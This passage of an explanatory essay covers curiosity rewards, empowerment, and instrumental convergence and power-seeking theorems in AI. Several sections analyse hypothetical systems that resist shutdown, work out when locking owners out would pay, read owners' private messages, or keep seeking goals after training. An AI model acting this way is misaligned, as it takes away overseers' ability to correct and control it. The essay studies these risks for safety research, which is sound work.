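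Singh and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They argue that such rewards make up for an agent's limitations, including a short life. An agent rewarded only for success could learn the best policy if it had unlimited time, a stable environment and an adequate way of representing that environment.

Their other experiment shows why a potential-based bonus would not always be enough. An agent lived among boxes that never contained food in the first half of its life and always contained food when closed in the second half. The best reward function gave a penalty of 0.01 for opening a box while hungry, compared with 0.05 for other hungry moments. The agent therefore practised finding and opening boxes long before it could eat from them. A potential-based bonus acts as a hint that experience overrides, so its effect might have disappeared before the food arrived. Too much reward for opening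 boxes was also harmful, because some agents opened them even more often but didn't take the time to eat.

Real designers are often in the same position as the search, since their systems have limited memory and training. They may get better results by also rewarding exploration, even if all they want is a cure. This makes it less clear what the trained system will pursue.

### From a reward to a motive

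The theorem of Ng and colleagues concerns which policy scores best, not what the trained system values. Suppose the cure system trains with a potential-based bonus for identifying proteins, and in every training task, identifying more proteins leads to better drugs. The best policy is the same with or without the bonus. But the system could still come to value identifying proteins for its own sake, because during training this would produce the same behaviour as valuing it as a means to better drugs.

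The task reward alone could have the same effect through goal misgeneralisation, with a useful step taking the place of Haydn in the earlier example. So removing the curiosity reward removes one possible source of a desire for discovery, but perhaps not the only one.

Exploration in animals is the main example of a motive that began as a means to something else. Singh and colleagues think evolution probably made exploration enjoyable because it helped animals to survive and reproduce. An animal can explore without knowing or caring about those benefits. In experiments, hungry rats sometimes explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach new ones. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

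Most psychologists concluded that evolution had built in the motive to explore. Psychologists had once tried to explain exploring as something animals learned because it had led to food, but children explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that connection. A motive learned this way also fades if the food stops coming, while the appeal of exploring lasts without it.

The comparison suggests that a process that selects for success can produce a creature that values something else, but it does not show that a curiosity reward must do the same to a machine. An animal's brain rewards it for exploring throughout its life, while many AI systems stop receiving training rewards before anyone uses them. If nobody changes the system's policy after that, the policy may contain a lasting preference for novelty, a habit of exploring in certain situations, or an ability to judge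 when exploring is useful.

Punjwani and Goldblum's student model learned from the solutions of explorers that received a curiosity reward. The student never received that reward itself, but a model that learns from examples may also pick up the habits that produced them.

### Could designers switch curiosity off?

In online debates about AI safety, some people argue that curiosity and empowerment are almost requirements for general AI. They say that a learner rarely gets feedback from the world on how well it is doing, and that even in some video games, a reward for the final goal alone is too rare to learn from. Knowledge and influence help with nearly any long-term goal, so a drive to gain them can guide learning long before the goal is in reach. These people think such a drive would be unsafe as a machine's only motive, and want designers to use it to get learning started.

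Their opponents often agree that a machine may need curiosity early in training, but think designers could switch it off once the machine can reason about what it needs to know. For example, a machine that wants to rescue someone from a fire already has a reason to consider every way out, so it doesn't also need to be curious about exits.

One objection is that situations change in small ways that nobody planned for, and a machine without curiosity might not notice a nearby fire hose or that the floor is getting hot. The reply is that someone might likewise insist that a chess program needs a built-in drive to protect its queen, since losing the queen is usually disastrous. But AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, had no such drive and still learned when to protect the queen and when to give it up. Likewise, if people can see that a machine is failing to look around,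 a sufficiently intelligent machine should be able to see this too, and correct it.

That reply is convincing when the machine can notice the gap. It is weaker when useful discoveries are so rare that the machine's experience gives it reason to stop looking, as in the example where only one patch of ground in 10,000 has a find under it. Designers could tell the machine the true odds, but only if they knew them.

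The two sides also disagree about where curiosity would lead. A purely curious machine could spend all its time studying the shapes of pebbles, or running a simple program that endlessly generates complicated patterns. A reward for learning progress might not prevent this, because pebbles and patterns, unlike a noisy television, always offer more to learn. Some opponents conclude that a general AI would need another drive to direct its attention towards people and language. Defenders of empowerment reply that a reward for influence would avoid this problem, because watching patterns gives a machine no influence over the world.

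The fading experiment in *Montezuma's Revenge* supports the view that removing curiosity can do lasting damage. But that agent learned by trial and error and could not reason about the value of information, so it didn't meet the condition for switching curiosity off. It was also still learning when the bonus disappeared. If the researchers had stopped training when its scores peaked, it would have kept the policy that earned them.

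Rentschler and Roberts' model and Jiang and colleagues' model learned to explore without a curiosity reward, so the claim that learning to explore always requires such a reward is false. Their tasks were small, however, and the results don't show what a general AI would need.

A motive may also remain after the reward that trained it is removed. If the system is still learning when the curiosity reward stops, other rewards can change its behaviour. If its policy is fixed, the training reward is already off, and any remaining desire to explore is part of the policy itself. Designers would then have to find that desire and train it away, which is much harder than setting a reward to zero.

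### What it would cost to explore enough

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under an assumption about its environment, an agent guaranteed to explore enough to become asymptotically optimal will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. Arguments that machines need curiosity tend to focus instead on the danger of exploring too little.

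The guarantee is called *strong asymptotic optimality*. An agent has it if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best possible from its current position. This is less demanding than it sounds, because an agent that has fallen into a hole only has to do as well as is possible there.

The theorem also assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. Under these conditions, any event will either happen or the agent will eventually lose any recognisable chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then with probability 1 the agent either gets destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that cannot destroy itself must have lost many ordinary abilities.

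The proof depends on showing that such an agent has to try everything repeatedly. Suppose it has pressed a red button ten times, with bad results, and will never press it again. There is a possible environment that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, but in which the eleventh press brings maximum reward forever. The agent would miss this reward, so it would not be close to optimal in that environment. The guarantee covers every computable environment, so the agent must press the button again. The same argument applies after every later press.

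If each attempt at an action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts. Its chance of survival approaches zero as the attempts continue.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that only have to be close to optimal on average over time. These include agents that use a version of posterior sampling. Such agents keep returning to dangerous possibilities they have not ruled out.

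The theorem does not apply to an agent that explores only when it expects to gain, because such an agent can stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, an agent can choose a safe action that earns half a unit every time, or a risky one. The risky action has a 50% chance of never earning anything. Otherwise, it earns nothing until some unknown moment and 1 unit every time after that, with a 25% chance that it works from the start. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value to the agent by 10%.

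On a scale where 1 is the maximum reward forever, always playing safe is worth 0.5. Trying the risky action once at the start, and going back to the safe one if it fails, is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the agent should try it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will never work rises to about 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, less than playing safe, so the agent stops for good.

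This agent may miss something, because the risky action might have started working at step 101, so it lacks the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues still think giving up is reasonable. The example uses the same kind of calculation as the choice between two treatments. An agent that explores as a means to reward can decide that another experiment isn't worth the risk, which an agent that must eventually rule out every missed opportunity can't do.

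Most real systems have no such guarantee, and the theorem gives no date by which disaster must happen, so it doesn't show that a curiosity reward will destroy a particular robot. But it counts against the idea that a system can never explore too much.

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, called Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. When Mentee expects to learn enough from watching, it lets the mentor choose the next actions. Otherwise it chooses the actions it expects to earn the most reward. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance that it asks for help falls to zero, as long as it gives little weight to the distant future and its initial beliefs allow for the mentor's actual policy.

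Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares, some of which contained permanent traps. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor did. It also earned more than three agents designed to be asymptotically optimal, which explored until they fell into traps.

Mentee can still fall into a trap when it acts on its own judgement, because the mentor controls only its exploration. Like systems that learn from human records, it can also be limited by what humans have tried. A system built this way to find a cure could rely on medical researchers to decide which risky experiments to run, but if they never tried the right compound, the proof would guarantee only that the system eventually did as well as they did.

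## Would a machine with only a task to do come to seek freedom?

An AI built to find a cure has to accept limits on what it may do if it leaves risky experiments to medical researchers. If it cares only about finding the cure, it doesn't dislike limits in themselves. But the researchers might forbid the one experiment that would have worked, or switch the system off before it finds the cure. This is one possible answer to Pinker's question of why a machine should object to interference. It assumes only that interference can get in the way of the machine's task, not that the machine values freedom.

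### The argument from usefulness

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal may still do harm. He predicted that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have "basic drives" to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and gain resources. Nobody would have to build these drives in, because a system would work out that they help with its goal.

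*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) repeats Russell's short version of the argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot sent to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to stay switched on, even if it places no value on its own existence.

Bostrom generalized this idea in his instrumental convergence thesis. An agent with a future goal can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists. For software, this need not mean protecting one particular machine, because a program that can copy itself loses little if one copy stops and another continues. Preserving the goal matters more, since a successor with a different goal wouldn't pursue the original one.

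A machine that reasoned like this would try to keep the goal it already had, like Häggström's paperclip maximizer. It would not want the freedom to choose its own goals, which Deutsch thinks a creative mind must have. Bostrom allows that an agent might sometimes change its goals. It might take on a new goal so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, or drop part of a goal that isn't likely to be worth the space it takes to store. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. If that is right, a rational machine might let its goals change, but it still wouldn't need a desire to choose them.

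Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took the argument about resources to an extreme. He imagined a machine, given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, that turned the whole planet, including the people, into computing equipment. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in 2026 without doing anything like this. That is only weak evidence against the argument, because Minsky's machine was powerful enough to take whatever it could use.

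### Measuring how many options a machine has

Money, time and working equipment all leave an agent with more options, so several researchers have tried to measure options directly. One measure is *empowerment*. As Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, it is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes *n* steps later:

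𝔈<sub>n</sub>(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*<sub>n</sub>).

Here *s* is the agent's present state, *A* is its next *n* actions, and *S*<sub>n</sub> is its sensor reading after those actions. *I* is the number of bits an observer learns about *S*<sub>n</sub> from knowing *A*, or about *A* from knowing *S*<sub>n</sub>, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could pick its actions. Engineers call such a maximum a *channel capacity*, the most information that a sender can get through a channel such as a telephone line. In this case the sender is the agent and the receiver is its own future sensors.

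If every action has a certain result, empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Suppose a robot on a grid can stay where it is or move one square up, down, left or right:

| Robot's position | Squares within reach in one step | Empowerment | Squares within reach in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
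| Against a wall | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

A robot rewarded for empowerment would therefore move away from walls. But if a strong wind blew it at random to one of five squares no matter what it did, its empowerment would be zero, because empowerment measures only what the robot can control.

Turner and colleagues object that somebody has to choose *n*, and that the measure can miss differences in control. Suppose the cure system works in one of two laboratories this month and with one of two compounds next month. In one institute each laboratory stocks a different compound, while in another each stocks both. In both institutes the system can reach two positions after one month and two after the second, so its empowerment is 1 bit at both horizons. But in the second institute it can combine the better laboratory with the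 better compound, which may be impossible in the first.

Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer looked at whole paths into the future instead. In their 2013 theory, which Hibbard (2015) describes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a system has high *causal path entropy* when it could follow many different paths over some period and none is much likelier than the rest. A *causal entropic force* pushes the system in whichever direction raises this entropy fastest:

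*F* = *T* ∇*S*,

where *S* is the entropy of the paths, ∇*S* points in the direction of its steepest increase, and *T* sets the strength of the push.

Their best-known demonstration was a cart with a pole hinged to the top. The force moved the cart so that the pole stayed upright, although nobody had given the system that goal. The force had this effect because more futures are open to the system when the pole is upright than when it has fallen.

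The demonstration shows that a push to keep options open can produce behaviour that looks like skill at a task, but not that the skill needs such a push, since a controller with the goal of balancing a pole can also balance it. The push works here only because balancing keeps options open, and many tasks require giving options up. Suppose the composing system writes in ink and has 12 choices for each note. Every note it writes divides the number of quartets it could still produce by 12, so if it valued options for their own sake, it would do best to leave the page blank.

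### When options serve a fixed goal

Hibbard gives an example in which counting options helped a program reach a goal that never changed. In 1980 he wrote a program to play Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's pieces. It judged a position by adding up several features, each multiplied by a weight it learned from how much that feature helped it win. A useless feature would have ended up with a weight of zero.

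The program improved greatly when Hibbard added one more feature, the number of moves open to the program minus the number open to its opponent. After that, nobody in his university department could beat it. People playing it often had only one or two legal moves, and had to make bad ones.

The program's goal was still to win. Counting moves was a shortcut, like the bonus for treatments tried on few patients, and a program that could calculate every game to the end would not need it. But such a shortcut can be a problem for other people, because half of this one consisted of taking options away from the opponent. Hibbard expects any system whose goals compete with other agents' goals to do the same when it helps, though he would call this an action and not a drive.

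### What the theorem on power proves

Turner and colleagues asked whether keeping options open helps with most goals, not just winning at Othello. They held the environment fixed and varied the reward function.

Suppose a machine must choose between two exits. The left exit leads to outcome A. The right exit leads to a hall where the machine can choose between outcomes B, C and D. The machine stays forever in the outcome it reaches, and it earns no reward on the way. If the rewards for the four outcomes come independently from the same distribution, with no ties, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The left exit then leads to the best outcome one time in four, and the right exit three times in four.

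The result doesn't depend on the particular rewards. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them to the outcomes. A gets the 4 in 6 of these, and one of the outcomes behind the right exit gets it in the other 18. Any reward function that favours the left exit becomes one that favours the right exit if A and the best outcome in the hall swap rewards.

The theorem extends this swapping argument to much more complicated environments. Suppose the futures open to the machine after one action include a copy of those open after another, once the states are relabelled. Suppose also that the machine can reach the states involved only through these two actions. Then, of all the ways of rearranging a set of rewards among the states, at least as many make the first action best as make the second best. This is the sense in which, according to the paper, optimal policies "tend to"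 keep options open.

Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the average reward per step that an agent could obtain from there, across many possible reward functions:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\*(*s*) is the maximum discounted reward the agent can get starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being there, and γ is the discount factor. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the machine's power is 1/2 behind the left exit and 3/4 in the hall. A hall with 9 outcomes would raise its power to 0.9, and one with 99 would raise it to 0.99. So under this distribution, each extra option adds less than the one before.

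The theorem bears most directly on freedom from interference in the case of shutdown. A machine that has been switched off stays in a single state, like A. If it could instead settle in any of 999 other states, being off is best for only one in every thousand arrangements of rewards. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. For most reward functions, including ones quite unlike the game's own score, the best policy doesn't let a ghost catch the player straight away, because being caught would put thousands of other final situations out of reach.

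This result applies to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. For an agent that maximises only the reward at its next step, the number of later outcomes makes no difference. If each exit opens onto a corridor with its own reward, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either exit.

Having more power is not always worth taking a longer route, either. Suppose a short road leads to two outcomes, and a longer road leads to the same two and a third. The machine has more power on the long road (3/4, compared with 2/3 on the short one), but the long road is better only when the third outcome is the best, which happens one time in three. Turner and colleagues use a similar case to show that gaining power can be a detour.

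They also state the theorem's limits. It covers optimal policies in a finite world that the agent can observe completely, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a chapter that extends the theory to learned policies. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) applies the result to helping others. If most agents benefit from having more choice, a machine can often help someone by giving them more options, without first finding out what they want.

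The figure of three in four in the example is for an observer who doesn't know the machine's goal. The theorem doesn't establish what a machine with a known task will value. The machine in the example chooses according to its own rewards, so if A is the best outcome, it takes the left exit, and giving up B, C and D doesn't reduce its reward. The owners of the cure system know at least what they asked for, although the system may have ended up with a different goal.

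### How much follows from ignorance about goals?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also asks what to expect of a rational agent whose desires are chosen at random. He finds that such an agent will be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. He does not find a general bias towards surviving, improving its own mind or acquiring resources.

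A bias in this sense can be small. An agent with four choices and no bias has a 25% chance of making each, so if it has a 26% chance of making one, it is biased towards that choice, though it will probably make a different one. Two of the biases can also conflict. In a reply to readers, Gallow explains that an early choice that leads to more choices appears in more of the agent's possible plans, but also makes its future less predictable. Which bias is stronger depends on the case.

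Critics of Gallow's method object to its assumption that how much an agent likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes another. With real goals, the two are related. A system that values a cure in one world will value it in almost every similar world, and most of those worlds may be easier to reach with a laboratory than without one. In *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) make a related point about both sides of the dispute. They argue that future systems will have particular goals, shaped by people's intentions and by training, so what is useful for those goals matters more than what is useful for a typical goal.

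*The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts most of Gallow's conclusions but still treats people's ability to overrule a machine as a disadvantage to the machine, whatever its goal. Its argument needs only two of the biases, towards keeping desires and towards having more choices later, and the paper admits that nobody has settled how strong they are.

### From useful to worth pursuing

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the argument conflates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. He accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about fairness.

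Russell imagines a superintelligent machine that must cure cancer as fast as possible and, within weeks, gives every living person tumours to test its drugs. The example assumes that the machine does not reconsider its plan. Thorstad replies that a machine able to do this would be unlikely to have such a crude understanding of what people meant. He put the plan to GPT-4o, already an old model, and it refused on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. This is reasonable evidence that language models understand the instruction, but much weaker evidence of what a system would do, since a system, like a person, may describe its conduct as better than it is.

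Thorstad's main objection to the theorem concerns how it counts outcomes. Suppose the designers replace outcome A, in which the machine is off, with Dreamland, a place the machine can never leave but where it can count any of nine flocks of sheep. There are now nine outcomes behind the left exit and three behind the right, so by the same reasoning the machine should prefer Dreamland three times in four. If the theorem were a good guide to behaviour, designers could make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland.

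Thorstad agrees with the obvious answer, that no sensible machine would see much difference between one flock and another, but points out that accepting it means giving up the argument from counting states. If nine states can be worth no more than one, the fact that shutdown is only one state doesn't tell us how likely a machine is to avoid it.

Thorstad's other objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more crimes he could commit against her than ways to help, so most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he narrowly escaped becoming one. Similarly, most rearrangements of a machine's goals might give it reason to avoid shutdown, but training doesn't pick one at random.

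Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that some arrangements are more likely than others because designers try to specify good reward functions, but add that reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. The theorem can't show how hard they are to find, because it doesn't model training.

### Comparing options without counting them

Tarsney tries to keep what is right in the argument while assuming very little about an agent's goals. He compares the sets of results an agent could bring about from different positions. If one position allows every result that another does and more, a rational agent with unknown goals will never do worse by choosing it, and is more likely than not to choose it. If the better position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as extra money or energy roughly does, the agent is almost certain to choose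 it.

This version covers survival without counting states. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so only one future is open to it. If it survives, it can usually produce much the same future by doing nothing, and it can do other things as well. Dreamland therefore doesn't refute this version. But the comparison ignores what a machine may have to risk or give up to avoid being switched off.

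In most real choices, an agent gains some options and loses others. Tarsney proves that in such cases, no ranking of positions by power can predict what every kind of agent is likely to do. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them, and each of the other three then has a 1/3 chance. A second position lets the agent pick a favourite, which then has a 1/2 chance, while the other three have a 1/6 chance each.

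| Agent's goal | Chance of success if it rules one out | Chance of success if it picks a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the one bad outcome | 100% | 83% |
| Reach the one good outcome | 33% | 50% |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the first position and the hard-to-please agent prefers the second, so someone who doesn't know which agent they are dealing with can't say which position gives it more useful power.

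The difficulty largely disappears if a machine has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent Tarsney considers would want that if it had to give up little enough to get it. In a world where many people and machines check one another, and where seeking power is risky, the argument lets us predict much less. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that wanting power to some extent doesn't mean wanting it enough to destroy everyone else. States compete for power, but they don't usually try to wipe out all their rivals.

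One agent's power also need not reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each willing to accept any topping another suggests, so each of them can get whatever pizza they like. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, as in Othello.

### What interference costs the two systems

The value of freedom from interference thus depends on the task and on what would happen without that freedom. Suppose the composing system has an hour to write its quartet, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody will permanently stop it before it finishes. Freedom from interference would raise its chance of finishing from 99.9% to 100%. The cure system needs ten years, and every month there is a 1% chance that its owners will end the project, so it has only a 30% chance of lasting all 120 months. If left running, suppose it would certainly find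 the cure at the end of the ten years, but no sooner. Freedom from interference would then raise its chance of success from 30% to 100%.

That is a large benefit, but trying to get it may be dangerous. Suppose each system could try to lock its owners out at the start, and that they would switch it off at once if the attempt failed. If a cure were the cure system's only goal, it would do better to try if the attempt had more than a 30% chance of success. The composing system would need more than a 99.9% chance. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether a machine could take control easily.

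A long project doesn't have to give any one system a long horizon. The owners might divide the search for a cure into 120 month-long tasks and give each to a new copy whose only goal is a good report by the end of the month. Each copy then has a 99% chance of finishing and gains nothing from protecting the project after its month is over. This holds only if the copies really have that goal, because if they all want a cure, each still has a reason to protect the next copy.

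The scope of the goal also matters. If the composing system's goal is just to write a quartet, it has nothing to lose from being switched off once it has handed one in. If its goal is to write the best quartet it can, another hour might always help. Even "find a cure" can be open-ended. A system whose goal is to be as sure as possible that its drug works could go from 99% certainty to 99.9% and still have a reason to run another trial, so it needs a rule for when the result is good enough.

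The system's reason to stay on also depends on whether its goal requires it to succeed personally. Suppose the cure system has a 60% chance of finding a cure if it stays on, and its replacement would have a 55% chance. Being replaced lowers the system's chance of success by 5 percentage points if its goal is for patients to recover, but by all 60 if its goal is to find the cure itself. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal. The example shows one reason why, since staying on looks much more useful when compared with nobody doing the work than when compared with the replacement doing it.

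Interference can even help a system achieve its goal, because people may stop a trial when they have information the system lacks. Suppose that 60% of the trials they stop would have killed 100 patients each, and the other 40% would have saved 100 each. Continuing all of these trials would kill 20 more patients per trial than it saved, on average. A system whose goal is to keep patients alive, and which can't tell the harmful trials from the helpful ones, therefore does better if it lets people stop them. It would have a reason to resist only if it estimated that people were usually wrong, or if its goal left out the harm they were trying to prevent.

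None of this leads to resistance unless the system can affect what people do. If the composing system can only put notes on a page, and its owners look only at the finished score, it cannot prevent a shutdown, so a plan to do so would be useless. A cure-seeking system with money, laboratory robots and an internet connection has many more ways to try. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* stresses that the outcome also depends on how a system makes its decisions. The argument assumes that the system pursues a goal over time, which the researcher Eric Drexler thinks advanced AI need not do.

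The search may need freedom in a different sense, that of having options. If each compound has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, a system allowed to test 10 compounds has about a 10% chance of finding a cure, while one allowed to test 100 has about a 63% chance. Permission to trade stocks would not help unless the project were short of money. The owners can let the system test any compound while keeping the power to stop it.

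A system that wanted freedom only to cure patients would have no use for it once they were well. If it still resisted being switched off, either it was not yet satisfied with the cure or it had come to value staying on for some other reason. It could come to value staying on even if nobody intended it. Bales and colleagues describe an agent that learned in training to collect shields because they protected it from monsters. When researchers moved it to a place without monsters, it kept collecting shields, though this was now wasted effort. A cure system trained on many long projects, in which avoiding interruptions always led to more cures, might likewise keep avoiding interruptions when doing so no longer helped.

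## Is "drive" the right idea for what moves a machine?

A cure system that kept avoiding interruptions after they stopped mattering would seem to have a drive. Whether the word "drive" fits depends on what it means, and psychologists argued about that for decades before anyone applied it to AI. Pinker's phrase "exploratory drive" comes from that argument. Psychologists proposed such a drive around 1950 to fix a theory that couldn't explain why animals explore.

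Psychology borrowed the word "drive" from machines. Robert Woodworth, who introduced it early in the twentieth century, said "I got it from mechanics", as Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci report in *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (2019). He meant the supply of energy that sets a machine in motion.

### Drives as bodily needs

The psychologist Clark Hull built the best-known theory of drives. His 1943 version traces drives to four bodily needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. An unmet need produces a drive, and any behaviour that reduces the drive becomes a habit. Things that regularly accompany food can become rewarding too, as Ryan and colleagues explain.

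*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a mathematical version of this idea. The body has a best internal state, called the set point. The drive *D* is the distance between the present state *H* and the set point, and the reward for an action is the amount by which it shrinks that distance:

reward = *D*(*H*<sub>t</sub>) − *D*(*H*<sub>t+1</sub>).

Suppose a robot's set point is a full battery, and its drive, *D*, is the percentage of charge missing. At 40% charge, the drive is 60. Charging to 90% lowers it to 10 and gives a reward of 50. Running the battery back down to 40% loses the same 50, so the robot gains nothing by draining itself to recharge. The rewards cancel over a loop, as potential-based bonuses do. Once the battery is full, further charging brings no reward.

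Hull's original theory could not easily explain why an animal would act before it needs anything, or why things like money appeal to us when they don't themselves reduce any bodily need. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* reports that the mathematical version can explain both, because a learner can anticipate a need and come to value whatever predicts that the need will be met.

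A curiosity reward such as the count bonus works differently because it has no set point. An agent walking round a ring of four rooms could go on collecting the bonus without limit. This kind of drive for novelty keeps pushing the agent towards one kind of behaviour, but unlike Hull's drives, it isn't a need that the agent can satisfy.

### The exploratory drive

Hull's theory suggests that an animal with no unmet needs should have little reason to do anything. The rats that crossed electrified grids to reach new places were an early problem for it, since the grids hurt them and the new places offered no food. Another problem came in 1950, when Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that kept working at mechanical puzzles without any reward. According to *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* (Di Domenico and Ryan, 2017), monkeys he rewarded played with the puzzles less of their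 own accord than monkeys that had never had a reward.

Edward Deci later found the same effect in people, who lost interest in an enjoyable activity after they were rewarded for it. The usual curiosity formula does not predict this, because it simply adds a novelty bonus to the task reward. If an experimenter rewarded a machine for solving a puzzle and then stopped, the bonus would be the same as if the machine had never received the reward. Giving a reward and then withdrawing it may therefore affect "curiosity" differently in a machine and in a monkey.

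Many psychologists explained the monkeys' behavior by adding drives to Hull's list, such as drives to explore and to manipulate things. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, accepted that anyone who thought in terms of drives would need an exploratory one, but warned against multiplying drives beyond reason. If each unexplained activity gets its own drive, the word only renames the activity. For example, a psychologist who says that monkeys solve puzzles because they have a puzzle-solving drive has not predicted when they will stop.

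Hebb once thought psychology could do without drives. Nerve cells fire without outside stimulation, so an animal with a living brain will be active, and the theorist only has to explain the direction its activity takes. An experiment at a city school seemed to support this. The school told more than 600 pupils, aged 6 to 15, that they didn't have to work unless they wanted to. Noisy pupils had to go out and play, and well-behaved ones were allowed to do more work. Within a day or two, all of them found they preferred working, within limits.

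Then colleagues of Hebb's at McGill University paid students $20 a day to lie in isolation, seeing nothing and hearing and touching very little. The students were content for perhaps four to eight hours, then became increasingly unhappy and wanted stimulation of almost any kind. Some asked again and again to hear a recording of an old stock-market report. One quit for a hard-labour job that paid $7 or $8 a day.

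An exploratory drive explains this fairly well, as Hebb admitted. His own view had more trouble explaining it, because a brain that supplies its own activity should not need stock market reports to think coherently. He changed his mind and identified drive with a system in the brain stem that keeps the rest of the brain alert. He called drive "an engine but not a steering gear", meaning that it energizes behavior but doesn't direct it.

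In *Motivation reconsidered*, White (1959) argued against an exploratory drive. Di Domenico and Ryan describe two of the objections. Exploring is unlike eating or drinking, which end the hunger or thirst that prompted them. Animals also often act to increase their supposed drive to explore by looking for new problems, whereas an animal with a drive of Hull's kind should try to reduce it. White proposed instead that animals have a general tendency to affect their surroundings, which appears when hunger and other strong needs are not pressing.

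Other theorists kept the idea of a set point but applied it to the mind. *On what motivates us* describes proposals that people act to maintain a best level of stimulation or to reduce uncertainty. Psychologists also disagreed about what exploring is for. *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops* contrasts a theory that unusual things provoke investigation with a theory that bored animals explore for a change of scene. Children often do both, first inspecting a new toy and then playing with it. The difference would matter for a machine in front of a television showing random noise. The picture always changes but offers nothing to learn, so a machine with a drive against boredom might watch it forever, while one with a drive to understand things would soon leave.

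According to *Chapter 9 Summary*, from an Oxford University Press textbook on learning, even hunger brings out particular kinds of behaviour rather than energising activity in general. It affects what an animal does to get food only if the animal has learned what the food is worth when it is hungry.

*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes an experiment with rats that had learned to run down an alley for food while hungry. They ran more slowly as soon as the experimenter tested them on a full stomach, without first having to eat the food and find it less rewarding. The textbook's rule can allow for this only if the rats already knew what that food was worth to them when they weren't hungry.

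The same test is useful for machines. An experimenter can remove the reason for a behaviour and see whether the behaviour stops at once, fades as the system learns, or continues.

### Hibbard's objection

Hibbard argues that Omohundro's "basic AI drives" are not drives. In his framework, an agent has a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to every possible course of events, and it chooses the action with the highest expected total. Because it has no other goals, it may spy on people or gather resources only when this raises the total. Hibbard therefore prefers to call such behaviour "unintended instrumental actions".

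Suppose a cure is worth 100 units to the cure system, and reading its owners' private messages would raise the chance of a cure from 50% to 52%. Reading them is worth 2 units on average, so the system does it. If the designers add a penalty of 5 units for reading them, the system would lose 3 units on average, so it leaves them alone. Now suppose the system also has a drive to gather information, worth 4 units for any new set of documents. Reading the messages is then worth 2 + 4 − 5 = 1 unit, so the system reads them even though the penalty is larger than the expected gain from a cure.

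The two descriptions therefore predict different behaviour when the stakes change. This matters to designers because a penalty large enough to deter a purely instrumental action may be too small to deter a drive.

Hibbard's framework allows for a machine that values knowledge. His book describes the *knowledge-seeking agent* defined by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, which gets more utility from events it had considered less probable, so it looks for experiences it can't predict. Hibbard would say that this agent seeks knowledge because its utility function is defined that way, and that an agent with a different utility function has no separate urge to learn.

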